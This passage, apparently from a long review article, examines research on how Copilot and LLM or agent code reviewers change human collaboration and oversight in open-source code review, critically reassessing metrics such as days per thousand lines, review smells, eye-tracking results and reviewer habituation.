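The results for coverage bots are also mixed. Comments rose after Ghost adopted Codecov and fell after Gogs adopted it, though each project adopted another bot at around the same time. Lance-Perlick defines the measure as comments by people but later expects the bots' own comments to raise it, so it is unclear whether people or bots wrote the additional comments in Ghost. The thesis also reports the same estimate and *p*-value for two different bots' effects on merges in two different projects, which looks like a copying error. The centrality rankings are more useful than these adoption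 results, as long as readers don't mistake a high rank for influence.

### Copilot users work with fewer people

AI can also change ties between developers by helping them write code, since a programmer who is stuck can ask an assistant instead of a colleague. The two large studies of this cover an early version of GitHub Copilot that suggested code as people typed but did not review pull requests. They are therefore about collaboration in general and don't show the effects of AI reviewers.

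*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) uses GitHub's rule for who got Copilot free. Maintainers of projects above a certain place in a secret popularity ranking got it free, and others had to pay after a trial. Maintainers couldn't aim for a threshold they didn't know, so this study is much closer to the scholarship example in the previous section than the coverage-bot study was. The researchers started with weekly records of 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024.

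They found that access to Copilot moved people towards coding and away from project management, and towards working alone. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that in this study coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of developers' activity, project management fell by 10 points, and the number of collaborators dropped by 79.3%. The abstract of the study's October 2024 version describes the shift towards working alone but gives no figure for it.

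A fall of 79.3% can't easily describe everyone who was offered Copilot. In the first year, only 16% of the top developers in the sample used it. Even if all of those users had stopped collaborating entirely, the average number of collaborators would have fallen by only about 16%, assuming they started with a typical number. Use increased in the second year, but the 79.3% figure is presumably an estimate for people who used Copilot because it was free.

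The meaning of the 79.3% fall also depends on how the researchers counted collaborators, which the review doesn't explain. The review adds that developers became active in 15 more projects, and Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted that they would branch out into smaller, newer ones. If a developer with four collaborators on one project starts 15 more projects alone, the average per project falls from 4 to 0.25, or by 94%, even though the developer keeps every collaborator. If the study instead counted distinct people across all projects, the fall would mean that developers had lost many collaborators. Without a clear definition, the figure doesn't show that four out of five working relationships ended.

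The decline in project management may be more relevant to oversight, because Hoffmann and colleagues count reviewing pull requests as project management. But they also count handling bug reports and planning, so the overall decline doesn't show whether people reviewed less.

The share of activity spent on project management can also fall because other activities grew. In the first year, the average developer spent 44% of their recorded activity on coding and 37% on project management. If that developer only did more coding, a 5.4-point rise in coding's share would lower management's share by only 3.6 points. The rest of the 10-point fall would require either less management or a large increase in the remaining activities. This calculation is rough because the estimates apply to developers near the cut-off, but it suggests that extra coding is not the whole explanation.

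*Beyond Productivity*, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, attributes the shift to developers turning to Copilot instead of their peers when they had a problem. That is plausible, but activity records can't show whom a developer would otherwise have asked. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, cautions in the same article that more independent work doesn't always bring better results.

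### More discussion in shared projects

Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, found what looks like the opposite. They studied 7,637 GitHub projects from January 2021 to December 2022, using GitHub's own records of where developers used Copilot. At least some developers used it in 4,491 of the projects. The researchers used the other 3,146 as a comparison group to estimate what would have happened in the first group without Copilot.

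After developers began using the tool, projects merged 5.9% more pull requests, and each took 8% longer to merge on average. Comments per merged pull request rose by 6.5%. The number of people commenting on each rose by only 1.7%, while comments per person rose by 5.9%, so most of the additional discussion came from people writing more. These figures don't show whether the same pairs of people were still in contact.

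Song and colleagues found that core developers completed more reviews in total, with more of them taking part and each doing more. This is evidence against the explanation that merging took longer because core developers were busy with their own code and neglected reviewing. Human reviews in these projects increased along with the amount of code, and the number of bug reports per merged pull request did not change significantly. But GitHub didn't assign Copilot to projects at random, so despite many checks the comparison could reflect other differences between the two groups.

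The two studies can both be right. Hoffmann and colleagues followed individuals wherever they worked in public, while Song and colleagues followed projects with at least three developers contributing every month. Someone who uses Copilot to start a program alone adds to the first study's shift towards independent work, but the new program is not in the second study's sample. Copilot also makes it easier for strangers to contribute to established projects. In the second study, the number of people with merged pull requests rose by 3.4%, and among occasional contributors the increase was larger for newcomers. Their changes drew more requests to explain the context than core developers' changes did.

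Core developers wrote 83% of merged pull requests on average, and Copilot raised their share by about five percentage points. Changes from occasional contributors also took longer to merge relative to the project's average. Song and colleagues warn that such delays could discourage these contributors and concentrate activity among core developers. Their data end six months after Copilot's general release, which is too early to show whether the newcomers stayed.

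## 207 projects that moved from human to AI reviewers

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong and colleagues followed 207 GitHub projects as AI began to review their pull requests, which none of the large studies so far had done. They collected 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to February 2026.

After the projects started using agent reviewers, two of the three groups in the study reached decisions sooner for each line of code changed. The warning signs of poor review did not become less common. The paper doesn't report what share of pull requests a person reviewed before and after the change, so it is harder to tell whether people reviewed less.

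### Three eras and three patterns of adoption

Each project's pre-LLM era ends when an LLM reviewer first takes part in a pull request. Its LLM era ends when an agent reviewer first takes part, and its agent era covers everything after that. A single trial is therefore enough to start a new era. To exclude projects that had barely used AI, Zhong and colleagues kept only those with more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each era, which cut 2,490 active candidates to 207. The sample leaves out projects that never adopted AI reviewers and those that went straight to agents.

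The researchers then plotted how often AI reviewers took part in each project's pull requests, stretched the eras to equal lengths and had an algorithm group the curves by shape. Three groups fitted best, though their separation was only fair (0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1).

| Pattern of adoption | Share of projects | Pull requests with an LLM reviewer, LLM era | Pull requests with an agent reviewer, agent era | Days per 1,000 changed lines, pre-LLM era | Change by the agent era |
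|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Rapid LLM | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Rapid agent | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

In the gradual group, more than nine in ten pull requests in the "LLM era" had no LLM reviewer, so LLM reviewers are unlikely to have caused a change in that era. The rapid agent group includes 12 Microsoft projects and three Google projects, and the paid staff at these companies may respond to AI reviewers differently from volunteers.

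Like the coverage-bot study, this one compares projects with their own past and has no comparison group. The agent era came last in every project, when developers were also using AI to write more of their code. Zhong and colleagues describe their results only as associations.

### Turning a review into a sequence

To compare reviews, Zhong and colleagues wrote each one as a list of turns. If an agent comments and a maintainer replies and then merges the change, the list is "agent, human, accepted". They searched for common types of list using Markov chains, which here are sets of probabilities for who speaks first and who speaks next.

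Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one chain starts with an agent 90% of the time, moves from agent to human 80% of the time, and moves from the human's comment to acceptance 70% of the time. The probability of our list under this chain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Under another chain, in which people usually go first, it might be 0.03, so the review belongs with the first chain. A computer starts from rough guesses, sorts the reviews among the chains, re-estimates the probabilities, and repeats until the chains stop changing. Ten chains gave the best fit after a penalty for complexity.

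In the LLM era, reviews in which people commented first and an LLM commented later were slower than human-only reviews in all three groups. They had a median of four human comments, compared with two in human-only reviews. When the LLM reviewer wrote more of the comments, with a median of two per review, people replied with a single comment in 75% of cases. Those reviews were as fast as human-only reviews in the gradual and rapid agent groups, but slower in the rapid LLM group.

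In the gradual and rapid agent groups, agent-era reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were faster than human-only reviews. In 75% to 95% of them, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person responded with one short comment. One such comment, on a change that the project then merged, read, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." That reviewer had apparently tried to reproduce the bug, but accepted the fix without having seen the bug occur.

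These comparisons are partly circular. The chains sort reviews by how the conversation went, so a pull request that people argue over at length is unlikely to end up in a group where people typically write one short comment. Short conversations also tend to finish sooner, whether or not an agent takes part.

The sequences also leave out human comments on particular lines of code, because Zhong and colleagues built them from comments on the pull request as a whole and counted line discussions separately. A maintainer who leaves 20 remarks on individual lines and then writes "thanks, merging" on the main page adds only one short human turn to the sequence.

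### Days per thousand lines

The study's measure of efficiency is

days from opening to decision ÷ thousands of changed lines,

so a lower score is better. Two days on a 500-line change scores 4, and two days on a 2,000-line change scores 1. The measure can produce odd results for small changes. A one-line correction that a maintainer merges within an hour scores about 42, while a 2,000-line change that takes ten days scores 5.

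Dividing by size would be fair if review time grew in proportion to size. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found only a weak correlation of 0.26 between size and time to merge, across 826,259 pull requests in 100 popular projects. If larger changes take only slightly longer, a project can improve its score considerably just by making larger changes.

Fairly small increases in the size of changes could produce these falls with no time saved. Changes would have to be 42% larger to explain the gradual group's fall from 8.5 to 6.0, and 76% larger to explain the rapid agent group's fall from 10.4 to 5.9. If every change grew by the same proportion, the median change in Kudrjavets and colleagues' sample would go from 22 lines to about 31 or 39. Zhong and colleagues report that the share of changes over 500 lines stayed flat across the eras, but growth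 on this scale would hardly affect that share.

They also used regressions to compare agent-era reviews with human-only ones while controlling for other factors. In the table below, −50% means the predicted chance falls by half, for example from 40% to 20%. In "agent-assisted" reviews, an agent plays a supporting role but does not start the review.

| Type of review | Pattern of adoption | Slower than the median per line | Took over two days | Over 500 changed lines |
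|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started by an agent | Gradual | −37% | −36% | +27% |
| Started by an agent | Rapid agent | −16% | −26% | +20% |
| Started by an agent | Rapid LLM | +39% | +42% | −55% |
| Several agents | Gradual | −50% | −48% | +29% |
| Several agents | Rapid agent | −13% | −16% | +54% |
| Several agents | Rapid LLM | +37% | No clear difference | −60% |
| Agent-assisted | Gradual | No clear difference | No clear difference | +25% |
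| Agent-assisted | Rapid agent | +13% | +26% | +29% |
| Agent-assisted | Rapid LLM | +53% | +88% | −51% |

For reviews with several agents or an agent going first, the per-line score improves wherever changes are larger and worsens wherever they are smaller. The same pattern would appear if the score mostly reflected the size of the change rather than efficiency. Agent-assisted reviews in the rapid agent group are an exception, since they involved larger changes and still scored worse.

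Zhong and colleagues list the number of changed lines at opening among their regressions' control variables and write that they removed none of these variables, but their results table has no row for it. Readers therefore can't check how much of the apparent gain is explained by initial size. The omission is strangest in the model of which changes exceed 500 lines, where initial size should be by far the best predictor. The earlier comparisons between eras and the ranking of review types by speed don't adjust for size beyond the division itself.

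A change can also grow during review. If reviewers' suggestions double a 500-line change to 1,000 lines and the review still takes two days, its score improves from 4 to 2 when calculated from the final size. The formula doesn't specify whether to use the original or final size. Using the final size could favour agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a related study of 300 projects, found that code grew more when developers adopted an agent's suggestions than when they adopted a person's.

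The two-day column is better evidence of a speed-up than the per-line figures because it isn't divided by the number of lines. In the gradual group, reviews with several agents were about half as likely as human-only ones to last more than two days, even though they more often involved large changes. Reviews this long also became less common across the eras. Some of the speed-up is probably real, but the per-line figures are a poor guide to its size.

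Other studies that measure review time without adjusting for the size of the change also suggest faster reviews, with exceptions. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used the introduction of Copilot's reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. Pull requests from human contributors became smaller and were reviewed faster, while those from bots, mostly rule-based ones, became larger and took longer. Because the bots' pull requests grew, a per-line measure of review time could have hidden some of that delay.

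Collante, Abedu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* that pull requests took a median of 9 hours when people sought help from a GPT model and 23 hours otherwise. They identified GPT use from mentions in the project records, so the two groups may differ in many ways. People also consulted GPT as an assistant rather than using it as an automatic reviewer.

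None of these times measures care. If people stop reading and merge whatever an agent has summarised, reviews will get faster by either measure.

### Six warning signs

Zhong and colleagues judged quality by "review smells", patterns in the record that may indicate a poor review. They adapted these smells from Doğan and Tüzün (2022), who compiled a list of bad practices from 39 publications and checked it with 32 experienced developers.

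| Smell | Rule used by Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision takes more than two days. |
| Review buddies | The same reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's pull requests. |
| Large changeset | The change exceeds 500 lines. |
| Ping-pong | Reviewers request changes in more than three rounds. |
| Missing context | The description is empty or lacks a linked issue or other context. |
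| Lack of review | No human, LLM or agent other than the author takes part. |

A smell doesn't mean that anyone missed a fault. A volunteer who replies after a weekend away causes a sleeping review, for example, and a three-day review may be more careful than a three-minute one. Before any AI reviewer was in use, between 81% and 84% of pull requests in the three groups already had at least one smell.

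By the agent era, that share had risen by 2.0 points in the gradual group and 2.5 points in the rapid agent group, but neither rise was statistically significant. In the rapid LLM group, it was significantly above its starting level in both the LLM era (by 8.0 points) and the agent era (by 4.4 points). Review buddies accounted for most of this increase, and the other five smells did not increase significantly in that group.

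Doğan and Tüzün's original list has a seventh smell, the "looks good to me" review, in which someone approves a change without paying much attention. All 32 developers agreed with the definition, and 31 rated the problem's importance at least 3 out of 5. But they doubted that anyone could detect it accurately, for the same reason that silent approvals are hard to interpret. Doğan and Tüzün therefore didn't try to count it, and neither did Zhong and colleagues, so both studies' counts leave out the smell most relevant to human oversight.

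### Review buddies

An author who always asks the same colleague for a review may get a friendly or narrow one. Doğan and Tüzün also worried that some parts of a program would then be familiar to very few people.

In the rapid LLM group, the share of pull requests with this smell rose from 45.9% before AI to 71.9% in the LLM era, then fell to 69.1% in the agent era. In the rapid agent group, it rose from 36.4% to 53.0% in the LLM era, and the smaller increase in the agent era was not significant. Across the LLM and agent eras, 16% of human-only reviews had the smell, compared with an average of 60% of reviews involving an LLM and 53% of those involving an agent.

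An AI reviewer can cause these increases without any person changing what they do. Suppose five people share a project's reviews evenly, so each handles a fifth of every author's pull requests and nobody has a review buddy. The project then turns on an AI reviewer for every pull request, and the five people carry on as before. The AI reviewer now handles all of each author's pull requests, so the rate goes from zero to 100%.

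Doğan and Tüzün's version of the rule would not have counted this, because they removed reviews by bots. They also ignored authors with fewer than 50 contributions, for whom a reviewer could easily count as a "buddy" after one or two reviews. Zhong and colleagues' published rule includes AI reviewers and has no such minimum. Their figure is a share of pull requests, while Doğan and Tüzün counted developers, so the two figures aren't comparable.

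Reviews involving rule-based bots also seem more likely to have the smell. Even before the first LLM reviewer, a review involving a person and a bot was nearly four times as likely to have it as a human-only review in the gradual and rapid agent groups, and around 11 times as likely in the rapid LLM group. The published rule for the smell doesn't mention bots. Perhaps the analysis counted them anyway, or projects that use bots also rely more on a few regular reviewers.

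The 15.1-point rise in the gradual group's rate during the LLM era is harder to explain, because LLM reviewers took part in only 8% of pull requests. A buddy must handle at least half of an author's pull requests, so an LLM reviewer with an 8% share could be the buddy for authors who wrote at most about 16% of all pull requests, and only if it reviewed exactly half of those authors' work and none of anyone else's. Most of the rise probably came from something else, such as a few people taking on more of the reviewing. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it deserves a closer look because it could mean that knowledge of the code was becoming concentrated in fewer people.

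Zhong and colleagues think the overall rise suggests that relying on one AI reviewer may narrow the range of views, which could happen if people defer to it or stop taking part. Recalculating the rate without the AI accounts would show whether code authors were also relying on fewer human reviewers.

### How many people still took part

The "lack of review" smell can miss a loss of human oversight because, by Zhong and colleagues' rule, a comment from an AI reviewer is enough to remove it. Suppose people review 70 of a project's 100 pull requests and nobody reviews the other 30. If the project then has an AI review all 100 and people cut back to 40, lack of review falls from 30% to zero while human review drops by more than two-fifths. The study also collected only reviewed pull requests, so it was poorly suited to counting those that got no review.

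The paper gives no direct figure for human participation by era. Zhong and colleagues say they calculated the monthly share of pull requests that each type of reviewer handled, including people, but they publish only the AI shares. Human participation can't be inferred from those, because when agents take part in 93% of pull requests, people may take part in all of them or in very few.

The closest evidence is that people typically wrote a single short comment in agent-led reviews. This suggests that people wrote less in those reviews, but it doesn't show that fewer pull requests had a human reviewer. The *Human-AI Synergy* study by Zhong and colleagues found that when an agent started a conversation about particular lines of code, nobody replied in 85% to 87% of cases. When people reviewed human-written code, about half of these conversations went beyond the first round. But an author can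 read a comment and fix the code without replying, so the lack of replies doesn't prove that people ignored the agent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) counts human reviews directly and reports that the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68% at one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that, in open-source projects that develop AI, the number of human review comments per line of code fell as the volume of code increased. This measure has the opposite bias to days per thousand lines, because extra code makes review look less thorough instead of faster. If people wrote the same number of comments on twice as much code, the rate would halve.

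## Where human reviewers look when a machine has commented or written the code

Because project records don't show what reviewers read, a few researchers have watched people review code in experiments. They either gave reviewers a machine's comments to start from or told them a machine had written the code.

The worry behind these experiments is over-reliance, or trusting an automated system more than its performance justifies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a system's output without enough checking. In code review, an over-reliant reviewer may accept a wrong comment or stop looking in places where the tool made no comment. People can also rely on AI too little, for example by rejecting a sound change because AI wrote it.

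*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review system of several AI agents and gives a hypothetical example of how an accepted error could spread. One agent links a small change to the wrong bug report, and the change's author approves the link without checking it. Later agents then summarise the change wrongly and pick reviewers who know a different part of the program. The example isn't evidence of how often people make this mistake.

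### Starting from a ChatGPT review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, to review small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults across 12 programs. Some were untidy or duplicated code, and others were errors, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16.

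The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT Plus, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that pointed out every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers had written that review but told the developers it was automatic.

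| | Working alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied at the start (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues that reviewers added (final minus kept) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
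| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted faults on average. People who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as people working alone, so they found few planted faults that GPT-4 had missed. Their reviews were longer mainly because they included more minor points. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings 1.6, though their agreement was only fair.

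Under the add-or-replace model from the first section, people and GPT-4 together would have caught about 71% of the planted faults if people had still caught half of them independently of the tool. They actually caught 50%. People may have searched much less, or GPT-4 may have found only faults that people would have found anyway, in which case people may have searched as hard as before.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that, in 240 real pull requests, ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the issues they had raised. Complete overlap between the issues that humans and ChatGPT find would therefore be surprising, though this may be different for faults planted in small programs.

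Tufano and colleagues conclude that people focused on the places the tool had marked. The 24 reviews by people working alone covered 484 different lines of code in total, while the 24 that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371. Everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4 received the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews would have overlapped and produced some of this gap however they searched. The number of lines covered per review did not clearly differ between the conditions.

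The complete review allows a better comparison. People working alone reported 7.7 issues on average, about two of which were planted faults and nearly six of which were other problems. People who had the complete review added 5.6 issues of their own, so they apparently kept looking for other problems about as much as people without help did. People with GPT-4's review added fewer, but GPT-4 had already listed almost nine issues, so there may have been less left to report.

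The experiment is too small to show whether GPT-4's review affects how often reviewers report planted faults. The regression estimates almost identical odds of reporting a given fault with and without the review, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 2.

Neither kind of automatic review saved time. People took somewhat longer with them, probably because they had to read the comments and check them against the code, though the difference was not statistically significant. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar effect in a randomised trial at Meta, where an AI system wrote the changes reviewers had asked for and reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Time in review rose by 3%, which could have been due to chance. There was no slowdown in a second trial, where Meta kept the AI's code collapsed unless a reviewer opened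 it.

Current AI reviewers are much more capable than GPT-4, so the complete review may now be the more informative condition. But that review made only correct comments and identified every planted fault, so it couldn't be used to test whether people would reject a wrong comment or find a serious fault that a usually reliable tool had missed.

### One comment from an earlier reviewer

In an earlier experiment, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether a single comment affects which faults the next reviewer finds. Working online, 85 developers each reviewed one code change containing three faults, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and pointed out one of the two similar faults. The researchers expected the comment to help people find the other similar fault but distract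 them from the fault of a different kind.

The researchers used two code changes. In one, the comment was about a function that didn't check its input for a missing, or "null", value. Reviewers rarely look for this because they expect whoever calls the function to have checked. In the other, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code gives the wrong answer.

| Subject of the comment | Fault to find | Found by people who saw the comment | Found by people who did not |
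|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing value | Different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Same kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment reminds people of faults they would otherwise overlook and doesn't distract them from others. They say people who saw the comment about missing values were 12 times more likely to find the second such fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share who found the fault was about five times as high.

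The evidence that comments don't distract reviewers from other kinds of fault is weaker than the evidence that they remind reviewers to look for the same kind. Across the two code changes combined, 63% of people who saw a comment found the fault of a different kind, compared with 71% of those who did not see one. The sample is small, so the true rate for people who saw a comment could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points lower to 11 points higher than for those who did not.

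Both experiments found that people use the comments they are given, and neither found a clear rise in missed faults. But Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automatic review only after the human reviewer has finished, while Spadini and colleagues see no reason to hide earlier comments.

The number of issues reviewers were given may explain the difference. One comment leaves most of the work undone and suggests a kind of fault to look for elsewhere, but a list of nine issues can look like a finished review. Neither experiment compared how reviewers responded to the same comments when they were attributed to a human and to a machine, so we don't know whether the apparent source matters.

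### Human-written code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from two open-source projects and predated ChatGPT's release, so people had written all of it. In two of the four files, the researchers labelled certain passages as generated by CodeForgeAI, an AI tool they had invented. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without the label.

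They measured fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of more than a fifth of a second on one spot, and the total length of these pauses indicates how long someone spent on a passage. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming.

People looked at the labelled code for longer. They spent about five seconds more than the usual 15 on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds more, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. The label made little difference for very short or simple passages. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

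Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. This conclusion depends on using the length of eye jumps to measure thoroughness. Someone who reads a difficult condition twice, or stops to work out what it does, has presumably been more thorough even if their eyes jump the same distance. An earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more faults.

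The study can't show whether the extra seconds improved anyone's review. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not count how many of them participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

Besides naming an author, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt, either to understand the code or to check that it did what was asked. Highlighting and a written description might attract attention even if the label named a human colleague. Repeating the experiment with such a label would separate these effects from the belief that AI wrote the code.

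Because the experiment used the same code throughout, differences in quality can't explain the result. For the same reason, it can't show how people review real AI code, which may be longer or more polished, or contain different faults. One participant, a game developer, said that strange code from a person probably had a reason behind it, while strange code from AI immediately stood out. Reviewers who look for strange code may be less suspicious of AI code that looks normal.

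In a larger experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of them from earlier experiments by Spadini and colleagues. A short message with each piece stated whether its author had used AI. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how participants rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they wrote. Describing the author as senior instead of junior did raise the ratings of identical code.

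Nearly all of these engineers (98%) used AI to write code, so they had little reason to think less of others for doing so. Some may also have missed the statement, which was not highlighted. The two results are compatible, because a reviewer can spend longer looking at labelled code and still give it the same rating. Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the planted faults participants found, so their study doesn't show whether the label affected the quality of review either.

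An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, measured mistakes by asking 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were wrong. Labelling the revisions as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong ones when the code was more complex. On that evidence, large and complicated AI changes threaten oversight more than knowing that AI wrote them does.

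### What reviewers say they check

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In the questionnaire for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 65% of respondents said they begin with less trust in an AI-written change than in a human-written one. While 78% said they consider the author's track record when reviewing human work, 58% said they consider the expertise of the person who prompted the AI when reviewing AI work, and only 32% consider the tool's reputation.

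Reviewers also reported relying on different evidence for human-written and AI-written changes. In the questionnaire, they chose what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%), while 29% chose working through the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, 24% chose tests and 55% chose working through the cases.

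Yet the share of reviewers who said they run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic was higher for AI-written changes (65%, compared with 52%). Reviewers seem to look at the tests more even though they trust them less. That would make sense if the AI also wrote the tests, because it could have made the same mistake in the code and the tests.

In the eye-tracking study, what reviewers said sometimes differed from what they did. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same standards, but even they tended to give the labelled passages or prompts some extra attention. One test manager, who expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people, claimed to pay labelled code little attention unless there was time to spare, yet the recording showed the manager spending more time on it.

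Participants who trusted AI more said they concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less said they concentrated on whether the logic was correct. If they did review this way, the more trusting reviewers would be more likely to miss a logical error, even if they spent as long on the code as the others.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower, and 56% said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments. These answers can't show how many inaccurate comments developers miss.

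### From minutes to months

A single session can show how people first respond to a tool, but complacency develops with experience. Someone who has checked 50 good suggestions has some reason to expect the next one to be good too. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, each program contained four planted faults on average, so there was always something to find. The participants also knew that researchers were recording them, and they didn't have dozens of other changes waiting.

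In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe how reviewers' attention might decline over a longer period. They used language models to label 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions, then built a diagram of causes and effects largely by hand. In this account, reviewers skim when they have too much code to review, and polished AI code makes them less suspicious. They then understand the code less and get less practice at finding faults, so their later reviews get worse too.

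These causal claims are hypotheses that Agarwal and colleagues have not tested. They come from what people have written about code review, and some of those texts may be marketing or written by AI. The claims still help identify what short experiments leave out, especially workload and the effects of earlier shallow reviews.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub, over about seven months of 2025. With the reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. A simpler comparison of the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

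Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect AI code less after repeated good experiences with it. They give particular weight to the finding that people who approved more also commented less.

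But people presumably write fewer comments when they approve a change than when they object to it. In the extreme case where approvals never come with comments, the reviews in the first tenth that weren't approvals must have averaged 1.40 comments each. If that average stayed the same, the rise in approvals alone would lower the overall average to 0.81 comments per review, which would account for almost all of the observed fall. People could have read just as carefully throughout and found less to object to.

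Reviewers may also have had good reason to approve more, because the coding agents improved during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality over time. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute mainly to longer queues.

Agarwal and colleagues' own GitHub data suggest the opposite. The share of merged AI-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Both trends could be real if more changes receive a human review but regular reviewers examine each one less closely.

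*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and reviewer fatigue among the subjects that still need controlled and field studies. For example, a company could, with its engineers' consent, plant known faults in a few AI-written changes each month and, before release, remove any that reviewers missed. If reviewers approved more changes over time but still caught the same share of comparable planted faults, their growing trust would be justified, but a smaller share would mean they had become complacent, even if they wrote as many comments as before.

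## Who reviews pull requests written by AI agents

The experiments in the last section show how people read code when a researcher asks them to, but not how often anyone reviews AI-written code in real projects. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular GitHub projects, and 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind. Only AI accounts had commented on another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

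In projects where the researchers could compare AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure, which suggests that people rarely look at AI-written changes, mostly reflects which projects and agents dominate the data. Both sets of figures probably miss a good deal of human review, because they appear to leave out formal approvals.

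### The data and the sorting rules

The pull requests come from a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It covers 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents up to 1 August 2025. Duma and colleagues used the part with comments and reviews, which covers 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), bot accounts, labels on the pull request and marks in the saved changes identify the agents in the dataset. A developer who copies code from a chatbot leaves none of these traces and would count as a human author.

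For comparison, AIDev includes a sample of pull requests from 2025 labelled as human-written, which come from projects with at least 500 stars, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Duma and colleagues checked by hand every account with "[bot]" in its name and every pull request whose description mentioned a tool such as Copilot or Claude. They removed 1,044 pull requests with automated authors, nearly 16% of the sample, and kept 5,574.

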